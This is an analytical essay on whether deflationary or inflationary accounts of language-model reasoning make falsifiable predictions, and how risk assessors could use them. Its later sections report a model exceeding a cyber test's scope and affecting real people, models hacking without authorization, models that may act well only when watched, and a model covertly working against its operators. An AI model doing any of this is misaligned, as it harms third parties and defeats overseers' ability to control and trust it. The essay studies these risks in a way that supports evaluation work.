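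Unlike GSM-Symbolic, the test also doesn't compare problems that models had probably seen with problems they hadn't, which is the comparison a deflationary account needs. Kelly and colleagues wrote their original questions from scratch, and kept each original or variant only if some model had failed on it. The twelve best models did about equally well on originals and variants, with differences of at most 4.5 points. Since neither kind of question was familiar, this result would be expected whether models retrieve answers or reason.

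Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often from misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. The nine best models were consistent 83% to 97% of the time on groups of text questions, compared with 64% to 89% on groups with images. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's models, lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

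Another test found a much larger visual weakness. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six leading models solved 10.6% of the tasks, which included counting tangled loops, while people solved 96.1%. We can't learn much from failures like these about whether a model retrieves or reasons, because even a good reasoner could fail if it saw the image poorly. A deflationist could argue that models see badly because they match images to familiar ones, but would then have to predict which images the models will get wrong.

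One kind of error favours a deflationary account. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. A model that retrieved solution templates would make these errors. They made up about 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, or less than 1%, although that share partly depends on how many altered puzzles the researchers included. People made similar mistakes. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

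The pattern of difficulty is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lack reasoning. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' worst tasks. A deflationist might reply that logic puzzles have a familiar format, so models can retrieve templates for them. Researchers could test this by pairing well-known logic puzzles with altered versions that people find equally easy and reporting the two scores separately.

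## Are the opposing accounts any easier to refute?

Model failures count against inflationary accounts, just as successes count against deflationary ones. But an inflationist can protect the claim that a model reasons by blaming each failure on something other than its reasoning.

### Two versions of the scaling hypothesis

Perhaps the best-known optimistic claim about AI is that models become more capable as developers spend more computing power on training them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, split this claim in two. Their weak version concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data that its developers held back from training. It holds that loss falls as a power law of computing power:

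loss ≈ a × C^(−k)

Here C is the amount of training computation, and a and k are constants. Early studies put k between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the task. Ten times as much computation cuts loss by about 15% at the lower value and about 55% at the higher one.

This version is easy to falsify, because loss could stop falling or follow a different curve. Developers rely on it when they use small training runs to choose the design of large ones. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin still call it uninteresting, because few people would care about loss if it had no connection with what models can do. Their judgment understates its value to engineers, but it seems right for this dispute. A deflationist can accept the power law completely, because a system that got steadily better at interpolating would also have a falling loss.

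The strong version of the opposing account is that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this is unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a model fails to acquire some ability, a proponent can always expect the next one to acquire it. Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" has a similar defect, because if a system passes one test, a defender of the claim can always propose a harder one.

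Someone could repair the strong version by naming an ability, an amount of computation and a test. They would also have to name the scoring method. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model's accuracy on each token rises smoothly from 50% to 80% to 95%. If its errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden leap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities came from scoring of this kind, and showed that leaps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared under a measure that gave partial credit. (The leap is real enough for a user who needs the whole answer.)

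The link between loss and ability is a separate hypothesis. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Parts of this claim are testable. For example, researchers found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board that affected its choice of moves. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that human tests measure the same abilities in models as in people. People who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Without similar evidence for language models, an IQ score for GPT-4 doesn't mean much.

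### The argument from fragile performance

Claims that a model has a particular ability are easier to test. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the usual argument against such claims, which they call the Robustness Strategy, in three steps:

1. If a model has some capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
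3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor might reasonably wonder whether the student had memorized the answers.

The inflationary account makes testable predictions, which Grzankowski and colleagues count as an advantage. If a model passes a test about a character's false belief because it can work out what others believe, it should also pass quite different tests of that ability. Deflationists use failures on those other tests to argue that the model lacks the ability. By the same reasoning, o1-preview's loss of up to 60 points on renamed planning problems counts against the claim that it had a general ability to plan.

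How much a model's failure counts against an inflationary account depends on what else could explain the failure. An inflationist can answer that the model has the competence but failed in performance. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction, and Millière and Rathkopf applied it to language models in 2024. They listed three things that might hide a model's competence: extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms inside the model.

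People have lapses of this kind too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to models' answers to the riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models have given it even when the riddle stated that the mother had just died. This mistake alone doesn't show that models cannot reason, any more than the Moses mistake shows that people can't.

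This is a fair defence of a model that makes occasional mistakes, but "extra demands of the task" could excuse almost any failure, because every task requires more than the ability it is meant to measure. Inflationists can also loosen their definition of the ability. As Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge, people disagree about how much a concept such as belief includes, and on an undemanding definition even a chess computer might have beliefs. They accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability, but they don't say how catastrophic.

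### Is tokenization to blame for "strawberry"?

Grzankowski and colleagues' main example of competence without performance is language models' miscounting of the letter "r" in "strawberry". They blame the error on tokenization, the splitting of text into chunks called tokens. This explanation has consequences that researchers can check, unlike a vague appeal to the demands of the task.

Tokens do not have to hide the answer. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of the numbers for its tokens:

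r("strawberry") = r("str") + r("aw") + r("berry") = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle learn how many r's each token contains and add them up.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested whether tokenization causes models to miscount letters. They said that a noticeable improvement when models received single letters would support this explanation, and that no improvement would count against it. On ordinary input, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82% of 500 words, and eight open models did so in 27% to 61%. Receiving single letters did not improve the models' counts, so Xu and Ma rejected the explanation. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, however, it made no mistakes on any of their counting tasks.

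The paper that Grzankowski and colleagues cite for the strawberry example also contains evidence against their diagnosis. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. The models rarely listed letters that weren't in a word, but they often miscounted letters that occurred more than once. Errors correlated weakly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). When a letter occurred twice, it made little difference whether both occurrences were in the same token. A later study of spelling puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that a word's length predicted failure better than its number of tokens did.

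But Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, got the opposite result with random strings of two letters. They told GPT-4o mini to keep a running count. On strings of 10 to 20 letters, its accuracy at counting the a's rose from 46% to 97% when punctuation forced each letter into its own token. Without the running count, separating the letters raised accuracy from 30% to 51% on strings of the same length, and only from 6% to 8% on strings of 30 to 40 letters.

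These results may be compatible. Separating the letters seems to help a model much more when it counts them one at a time than when it has to give the total at once. If so, tokenization causes some of the mistakes, but not all of them.

*SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested recent models in 11 configurations, found that counting characters was often easier in random strings than in English words. An account based on familiar patterns would predict the reverse. Tokenization explains at least part of the difference, because tokenizers pack about 3.2 characters into each token of English but only 1.9 into each token of a random string. The same tests also count against the excuse that a model would have succeeded if allowed to reason. On one task, recognizing palindromes, switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.6-27B lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points.

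Researchers can also check for hidden competence by looking inside a model. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The open models they studied, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, did little better than chance at choosing whether a letter occurred once, twice or three times in a word. Yet the probes could usually read the right count from the model's activity at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Layers near the output then suppressed the right answer, often in favour of "1". *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes a counting failure to how information is routed inside the model.

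| Explanation of a wrong count | What should follow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot see the letters | Separating them should fix the mistake | No gain for Xu and Ma; a large gain for Zhang and colleagues when the model kept a running count |
| The model has trouble adding up repeats | Repeated letters should cause more errors | Fu and colleagues found this in all eight models |
| The model has the count but does not use it | A probe should find the count | Datta and colleagues found it in small models |
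| Something interfered with performance | Nothing in particular | Any failure fits |

Boman suggests a general way to keep such explanations out of the last row. Change one stage of the process, such as how the software divides a word into tokens, keep the rest the same, and measure the change in the error rate:

Δ = error rate before the change − error rate after it

If tokenization causes the errors, dividing the same word differently should change the model's performance. If the model lacks a written record of the letters, a correct spelling in the prompt should improve its performance and a corrupted one should worsen it. Boman cautions that a positive Δ doesn't prove that the stage was the only cause, because the stages interact. He has not yet reported any experiments.

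An excuse should also cover only certain kinds of failure. Tokenization may explain why a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry", but it cannot explain why a model wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis in a word problem. If someone blames "distraction" for the kiwis and "perception" for a miscounted picture, each explanation needs its own test. Otherwise, they could explain away any failure by adding another excuse.

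### The parrot test

Inflationists also need to commit to specific claims when they cite successes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) showed that probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's internal activity, and many people took this as proof that language models were more than stochastic parrots. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) replied in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* that a successful probe shows much less than that.

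The first test used a small, untrained neural network. Its inputs were noisy coordinates of places, mixed with 490 columns of random numbers. A probe of the network still produced a rough map of the world. This is a useful warning, but the comparison with Llama 2 isn't quite fair, because the untrained network received the coordinates as input, whereas Llama 2 received only names and must have learned where the places were.

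A later experiment in the paper comes closer to testing understanding. It used FOMC-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank as "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" or neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a probe to predict inflation from the model's internal activity. They then gave the model sentences about rising and falling prices, and sentences in the same style about rising numbers of hawks and falling numbers of doves, including one that warned of a drift into "dovelation territory".

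For comparison, they fed the probe random noise and averaged its predictions. Their parrot test has three hypotheses, which differ in whether the probe's predictions depart significantly from that average:

| Hypothesis | Sentences about prices | Sentences about birds |
|---|---|---|
| H0: null | No difference | No difference |
| H1: stochastic parrots | Difference | Difference |
| H2: more than mere stochastic parrots | Difference | No difference |

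To support H2, the probe had to react to sentences about prices and ignore those about birds, but it reacted to both. Its typical prediction was above the average for rising prices and below it for falling prices, and sentences about birds produced the same pattern somewhat more weakly. Altmeyer and colleagues concluded that they had some evidence against H0 and none against H1. They had only ten sentences of each kind, too few to establish statistical significance, and noted that passing the test would not have proved H2.

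An inflationist could object that the probe failed, not the model. The probe was trained only on central bank statements, so nothing had taught it to ignore birds. This is another competence defence, and it can be tested by training a new probe on both kinds of sentence and checking whether it can tell new examples apart. The objection also applies to favourable results. The probes that found letter counts in small models show that the information was there, but not that the models had counted anything.

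The test also has a statistical flaw that favours H2. A small sample can miss a real difference, so using fewer sentences about birds makes the probe more likely to seem unaffected by them. A better test would set a margin in advance, for example that birds must move the prediction by less than a tenth as much as prices do.

Even so, the test's form is worth copying because the rival views predict different results. Both sides could design a similar test for letter counting. An inflationist might predict at least 95% accuracy on invented words if the letters are separate and the model can write out its count. A deflationist might predict at most 70% because the words are unfamiliar. They would also agree on the words, the scoring and a follow-up experiment for each permitted excuse, and publish all this before the test, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend for claims about emergent abilities.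 A score of 85% would refute both predictions.

### Which side has taken more risks?

The vaguest claims on both sides are equally hard to refute. "It only predicts the next token" fits any result, and so does "new abilities will emerge with scale". Among the more careful claims, deflationary ones are easier to refute, partly because one clear success disproves the claim that no model of a certain kind can do a task. The claim that a model has an ability is compatible with a failure, since people also sometimes fail to use abilities they have. To make that claim falsifiable, an inflationist has to state how often a competent model should succeed, and few do.

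Deflationists have made the more specific claims about what models can and cannot do. Bender and Koller said that no pure language model could complete a particular sum, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach a particular score within a year, and McCoy and colleagues predicted which answers would cause the most mistakes. Some of these predictions failed, but they could fail only because they were specific. The weak scaling hypothesis is more precise than any of them, but it concerns loss, not reasoning. Some inflationists also made risky predictions, including friends of Patel who expected training on correct answers to improve reasoning within a couple of years. Grzankowski and colleagues are more cautious. They defend only some attributions of mental states, a position that is hard to refute because it implies so little.

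The two sides also disagree about what to believe when the evidence is unclear. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should presume that something has a mind if it behaves as if it does, unless we find a reason not to. Altmeyer and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who makes strong claims for AI. Each side can therefore count an ambiguous result in its own favor. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they depend on how probable each side said the result was, not on which view is the default. To take as big a risk as Chollet did, an inflationist would have to name a task that models cannot yet do, a score and a date, and say which excuses they would not make if the models fell short.

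## Which deflationary predictions can risk assessment use?

Regulators, insurers and AI companies have to decide which precautions a model needs before anyone knows everything it can do. A deflationary account could help them by giving good reasons to think a model won't be able to do something dangerous. If they relied on the account and it was wrong, they would take too few precautions.

### What an assessor needs from a prediction

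A risk assessor can use a prediction if it names a capability, states a condition or a date, and gives a probability or a bound. Some official statements nearly meet these criteria. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. The rating also applies if the model can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, judged in June that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

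| Statement | Capability | Condition or date | Probability or bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 is probably unable to automate research projects | Research and development | Projects of several weeks, fully and reliably | "Likely", with no number |
| A model that can attack hardened systems is "Critical" | Exploiting unknown flaws, or novel attacks | Without human help | None, since this is a definition |
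| Language models only predict the next token | None | None | None |
| An invented example: models will solve at most 5% of attack tasks that resemble nothing in their training data | Attacking computer systems | No close training examples, until the end of 2027 | 5% |

The word "novel" in OpenAI's definition has the same problem as "recombination", because someone can describe almost any attack as a new arrangement of old techniques.

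A risk assessment can depend heavily on a claim about what models cannot do. In an October 2026 review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well.

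The argument's first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is also about capability. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

An argument of this kind stops working when the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. So an assessor would like to know where the models' limits are and how long they will last, and might be able to learn both from a good deflationary account.

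Testing alone often can't provide a bound. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Even when a model fails every attempt, the bound may be loose. After n independent failures, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the results, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

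upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten trials are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred trials with a rate of up to 3%. An account that gave independent reasons to expect failure could lower these limits.

### A forecast of 20%

Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous-capability test within a year. A colleague tells her that language models are just sophisticated autocomplete. If that description is compatible with both a pass and a failure, she should leave her forecast at 20%.

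Another colleague offers an account on which models cannot pass such tests unless their training data contain close examples. He defines "close", and the developer searches the data and finds none. On his account, the chance of a pass is now at most 2%. The assessor thinks he is as likely to be right as wrong, and would keep her figure of 20% if he is wrong. Her new forecast is

P(pass) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11%

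This could change her recommendation. Suppose precautions cost £15 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if the model has the capability. They are worth buying if the probability that it does is above 15%, so she would have recommended them at 20% but not at 11%.

If the model passes, her confidence in the account should fall from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.02) / 0.11 ≈ 9%

If the model fails, her confidence in the account rises only to about 55%, because she expected a failure anyway. A pass would lower her confidence much more than that. This seems fair, since someone who persuades an assessor to drop a precaution should lose credibility if the precaution was needed. The colleague can't avoid that loss by deciding after a pass that some document was a close example, because he defined "close" before the search.

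### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since run a test much like this one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that the next best model completed 16 steps on average.

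AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy. It worked with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. To succeed, a model would have to find a route that the designers had not put there.

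| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. She also reports that, according to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

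How strongly this result counts against a deflationary account depends on what counts as a close training example. AISI had only just built Zero Energy and did not plan a route, so no one could have published a guide to breaking into it. If a model can solve a problem only when its training data included a worked solution to that problem, it should have failed. An assessor who relied on that assumption would have wrongly put the chance of success near zero.

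However, the internet has plenty of general advice about attacking company networks. If a manual on a common technique counts as a close example, the account never ruled out success and should not have lowered anyone's forecast. The intermediate version, in which a model can combine a few familiar techniques but not many, might have been useful if someone had specified in advance how many.

The result has some qualifications. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The first two mostly affect how dangerous the models would be in practice. The setup error matters more to this dispute because it may have let the models skip some difficult steps. Anyone who had proposed a limit on the number of steps could reasonably ask AISI to repeat the test. All 23 successes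 also came on one network, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 23 independent ones.

AISI was surprised too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An assessor might have made a better forecast using Marcus's prediction that AI will improve fastest where a computer can check the answers, since it is usually easy to check whether an attack has worked.

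### Removing hazardous material from the training data

If a model's abilities come from its training data, a developer who removes all the text about a dangerous subject should get a model without the corresponding skill. This prediction is attractive for risk assessment because it specifies a capability and a condition, and developers can act on it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out text related to biological threats and then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats largely failed to teach them the missing material. But the models could use the information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool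 might.

The main result supports filtering as a precaution, but it is only weak evidence for a deflationary account. Inflationists also expect a model to fail questions about facts missing from its training data, just as a brilliant person who had never studied biology would fail a biology exam. Both sides would give the result a high probability, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to test whether a filtered model can work out what was removed. They could leave the basic chemistry and biology in the training data, remove a harmless technique that follows from them, and see whether the model reinvents it. Given more time to reason, a model that can reason from principles should recover some of the lost ability, while one that only retrieves solution templates should do no better. Filtering is a much weaker precaution against a model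 that can rediscover what its developers removed.

An assessor should be careful about assuming that the material is really gone. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, models learned procedures from documents, and such procedures may appear in thousands of harmless texts. The small models of Zhao, Tan and colleagues needed very little new data to learn an unseen combination. Missing a little material, or letting the model search the web, might therefore undo much of the benefit of filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, however, the filtered models resisted retraining, so the amount of leakage that matters probably varies by skill.

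For hacking, the prediction may be of little use. Developers could remove descriptions of known attacks, but they would also have to remove much of what a model needs to write and repair ordinary software.

### Does unreliability make a model safer?

Deflationary accounts also predict that models will be less reliable on unusual cases. Decent evidence supports this, including lower scores on renamed planning problems. *Humanity's First Exam* found that even on easy questions, the leading models were less consistent than their single-try scores suggested.

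An assessor might be tempted to conclude that a model is too unreliable to be dangerous. Whether that follows depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it has a 30% chance of completing an attack each time, as Mythos Preview's record on "The Last Ones" suggests, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Unreliability would hardly hinder a criminal who can afford ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, so the price would deter few people from trying again.

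A single mistake might expose a model that was secretly acting against its own operators. Suppose its plan has 20 steps, and any failure gets it caught. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 36% of the time. If the steps are unusual enough to lower the rate for each step to 85%, the plan works only 4% of the time. A deflationary account that predicted even this modest loss of reliability would therefore be valuable evidence of low risk.

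The calculation assumes that the model can't recover from its mistakes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes a test of complete attacks that includes recovering from failures along the way. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of the company's test suites. The reliability of each step becomes less important as models get better at noticing that a step has gone wrong.

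The prediction also needs a measure of how unusual a case is, and difficulty is a poor substitute. On Irregular's test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. An assessor who expected a lower score on Hard than on Medium would have been wrong. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. A deflationist who thinks the Elite challenges differ in kind could give a probability that they will still be unsolved on a particular date.

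### Will good behaviour carry over?

Developers train models to be honest, to refuse dangerous requests and to stay within their instructions. If models learn these behaviors as a set of patterns, the behaviors might fail in situations unlike those in training. Risk assessors take this possibility seriously, and it is one of the few deflationary predictions that increase the estimated risk.

An incident in AISI's cyber testing may be an example. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, they suggest a true rate between 11% and 35% in that setting.

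The rate in any other setting could be quite different. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) looked for a general ability to cope with unfamiliar data and did not find one. They trained models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how two sentences are logically related, such as whether one follows from the other. They trained each model on one collection of sentence pairs and tested it repeatedly on seven others during training.

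A model that improves on the familiar test will usually improve on the others too, which could make it seem that success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated how much better or worse a model did on each unfamiliar test than its familiar score would suggest:

residual = actual score − score expected from the familiar test

The residuals for different tests sometimes rose and fell together and sometimes moved in opposite directions. A pair of tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The largest OPT model scored 86% on one unfamiliar test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would have scored 50%.

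The study covered only one type of task and models with up to about 32 billion parameters, and it measured accuracy rather than good behaviour. It is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a model that behaves well in one new setting will behave well in others. But a safety case that rests on one unfamiliar test depends on the result carrying over, and this study gives some reason to doubt that it will. The study also poses a problem for the prediction that reliability falls on "unusual cases", since a model may handle one kind of unusual case well and another badly.

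Even if good behaviour in tests fails to carry over, the model may not be relying on patterns. Some people worry about models that reason well, have goals their developers don't share, and behave well only when they think someone is watching. Such a model would also behave worse outside its tests. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models might notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being evaluated, and that they might be misaligned in some contexts but not others.

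Researchers could test whether a model has learned shallow patterns of good behaviour or is hiding its aims by independently varying how familiar a situation is and whether it looks like a test. If the patterns are shallow, the model should behave worse in unfamiliar situations, even when they are obviously tests. If it is hiding its aims, it should behave worse when a situation doesn't look like a test, even if the task is routine. An assessor needs to know which explanation is right, because more varied training might fix the first problem and conceal the second.

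Developers can also protect the claim that a model is safe by blaming the test. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents of unauthorized hacking by Claude were best explained by a misconfiguration, not by misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a complaint about the letter by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, notes that Anthropic later walked it back, and reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration may well have contributed to some of the incidents. To show that it was the cause, Anthropic would have to correct the configuration, keep the same temptation in place, and report how often the model still misbehaves.

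### Context-directed extrapolation

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) try to explain both the successes and the failures of language models, and to specify what would count against their account. They argue that a model extrapolates from "priors", or expectations acquired in training, and that the context determines which priors it uses. They call this context-directed extrapolation.

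For example, a model trained only to predict text can complete "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. The two solved examples lead it to add one to the correct sum. A model that has learned to follow instructions can do the same from a description of the task, without any examples.

Bonial and colleagues argue that models reach understanding, in a limited sense, but not application. They borrow these terms from an education research scale that runs from remembering through understanding to applying, with more advanced abilities above that. A student who understands what a verb is can give examples and recognize familiar ones. A linguist who applies this knowledge can work out which words are verbs in a language she has never studied.

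Their evidence includes tests that change a familiar task in an unusual way, such as arithmetic in base 9. They also cite a test on which the best model recognized social blunders about half as often as children aged 9 to 11. That model was a version of Flan-T5 in a 2023 study, so its result is weak evidence about the models companies now deploy.

The account makes two predictions. The more useful one is that results will vary a lot on tasks that require application when the relevant priors are weak, even if the model does well on easier tasks. The other, as Bonial and colleagues word it, is that prompt changes that preserve the meaning of a task should affect the results more than changes that preserve its appearance but disrupt the cue that selects the right prior. This is puzzling, because if the context selects the priors, disrupting the cue should have a large effect. Anyone testing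 this prediction would first have to settle which change is supposed to matter more.

They also say what would refute their account, which few others do. The account would be "incomplete" if a model maintained its performance on application tasks when someone deliberately changed the context to rule out help from training priors. This condition is hard to meet because they also count expectations learned in later stages of training as priors, and there may be no task for which every prior is useless. The invented languages of Zimmerman and colleagues come fairly close to such a task, but scores fell when familiar characters were unavailable. They don't specify how large a drop their account allows, so it is unclear whether this result counts as maintained performance.

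The account's scope is a more serious problem for risk assessment. Bonial and colleagues restrict the account to models that work only with text. They exclude agents and models that use tools because tools and feedback can change what a system can do, which is a good reason. But the account then makes no prediction about systems like those that broke into Zero Energy, since those systems ran experiments and built their own tools. An assessor can't use it to lower a forecast for such a system.

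They do draw some conclusions about danger. They write that a model guided by examples in its prompt will never gain agency, because the user's input always limits what it does. They also think the account reduces the need to attribute intent or deception to models, since a prompt can produce much of the behaviour that looks strategic by eliciting particular priors.

The deflationary account may correctly describe what happens inside some models, but it doesn't show that they are safe. A person harmed by an unauthorized attack is no better off if the model had no intentions. If certain prompts elicit deceptive behaviour, an assessor needs to know how often such prompts occur in ordinary use and how much harm follows. The account could help if it predicted which prompts would be dangerous before anyone tried them.

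Bonial and colleagues' practical advice is easier to use, and it makes sense whether or not models can reason. They recommend changing a test so that it looks the same but has the opposite answer, rewording each prompt several times, and treating large swings in the results as a warning. They also suggest that companies keep running a small set of such tests after they release a model.

### Does the parrot image weaken demand for regulation?

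A deflationary description can affect risk even if it predicts nothing about models, because it may influence what people do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* argues that someone who knows little about language models and thinks of them as parrots might underestimate them, and so be more vulnerable to the risks of using them. It adds that thinking of models as parrots might also reduce demand for regulation, since few people see a need to regulate parrots.

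One reply is that the people who introduced the parrot image used it to warn about harms such as biased text, and that Bonial and colleagues share this concern even though they reject the image. Someone who believes that a chatbot has no idea what it is saying has a good reason to keep it out of hospitals and courts. On this view, the inflated descriptions are the dangerous ones, because they encourage people to trust systems that don't deserve it.

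Both effects could be real, because they concern different risks. The parrot image probably makes people more worried about relying on a model's answers and less worried about how someone could misuse a very capable model. A legislator who accepted it might support rules on bias and accuracy but see no point in testing whether a model can break into a hardened network, which would have been a serious mistake in 2026.

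Researchers could measure how large these effects are by describing the same model to one group as a stochastic parrot and to another as a system that reasons. They could then ask both groups how likely the model is to give bad medical advice, how likely it is to carry out a cyberattack, and which laws they would support. If the worry in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* is correct, the first group should give the cyberattack a lower probability and be less willing to require tests for it.
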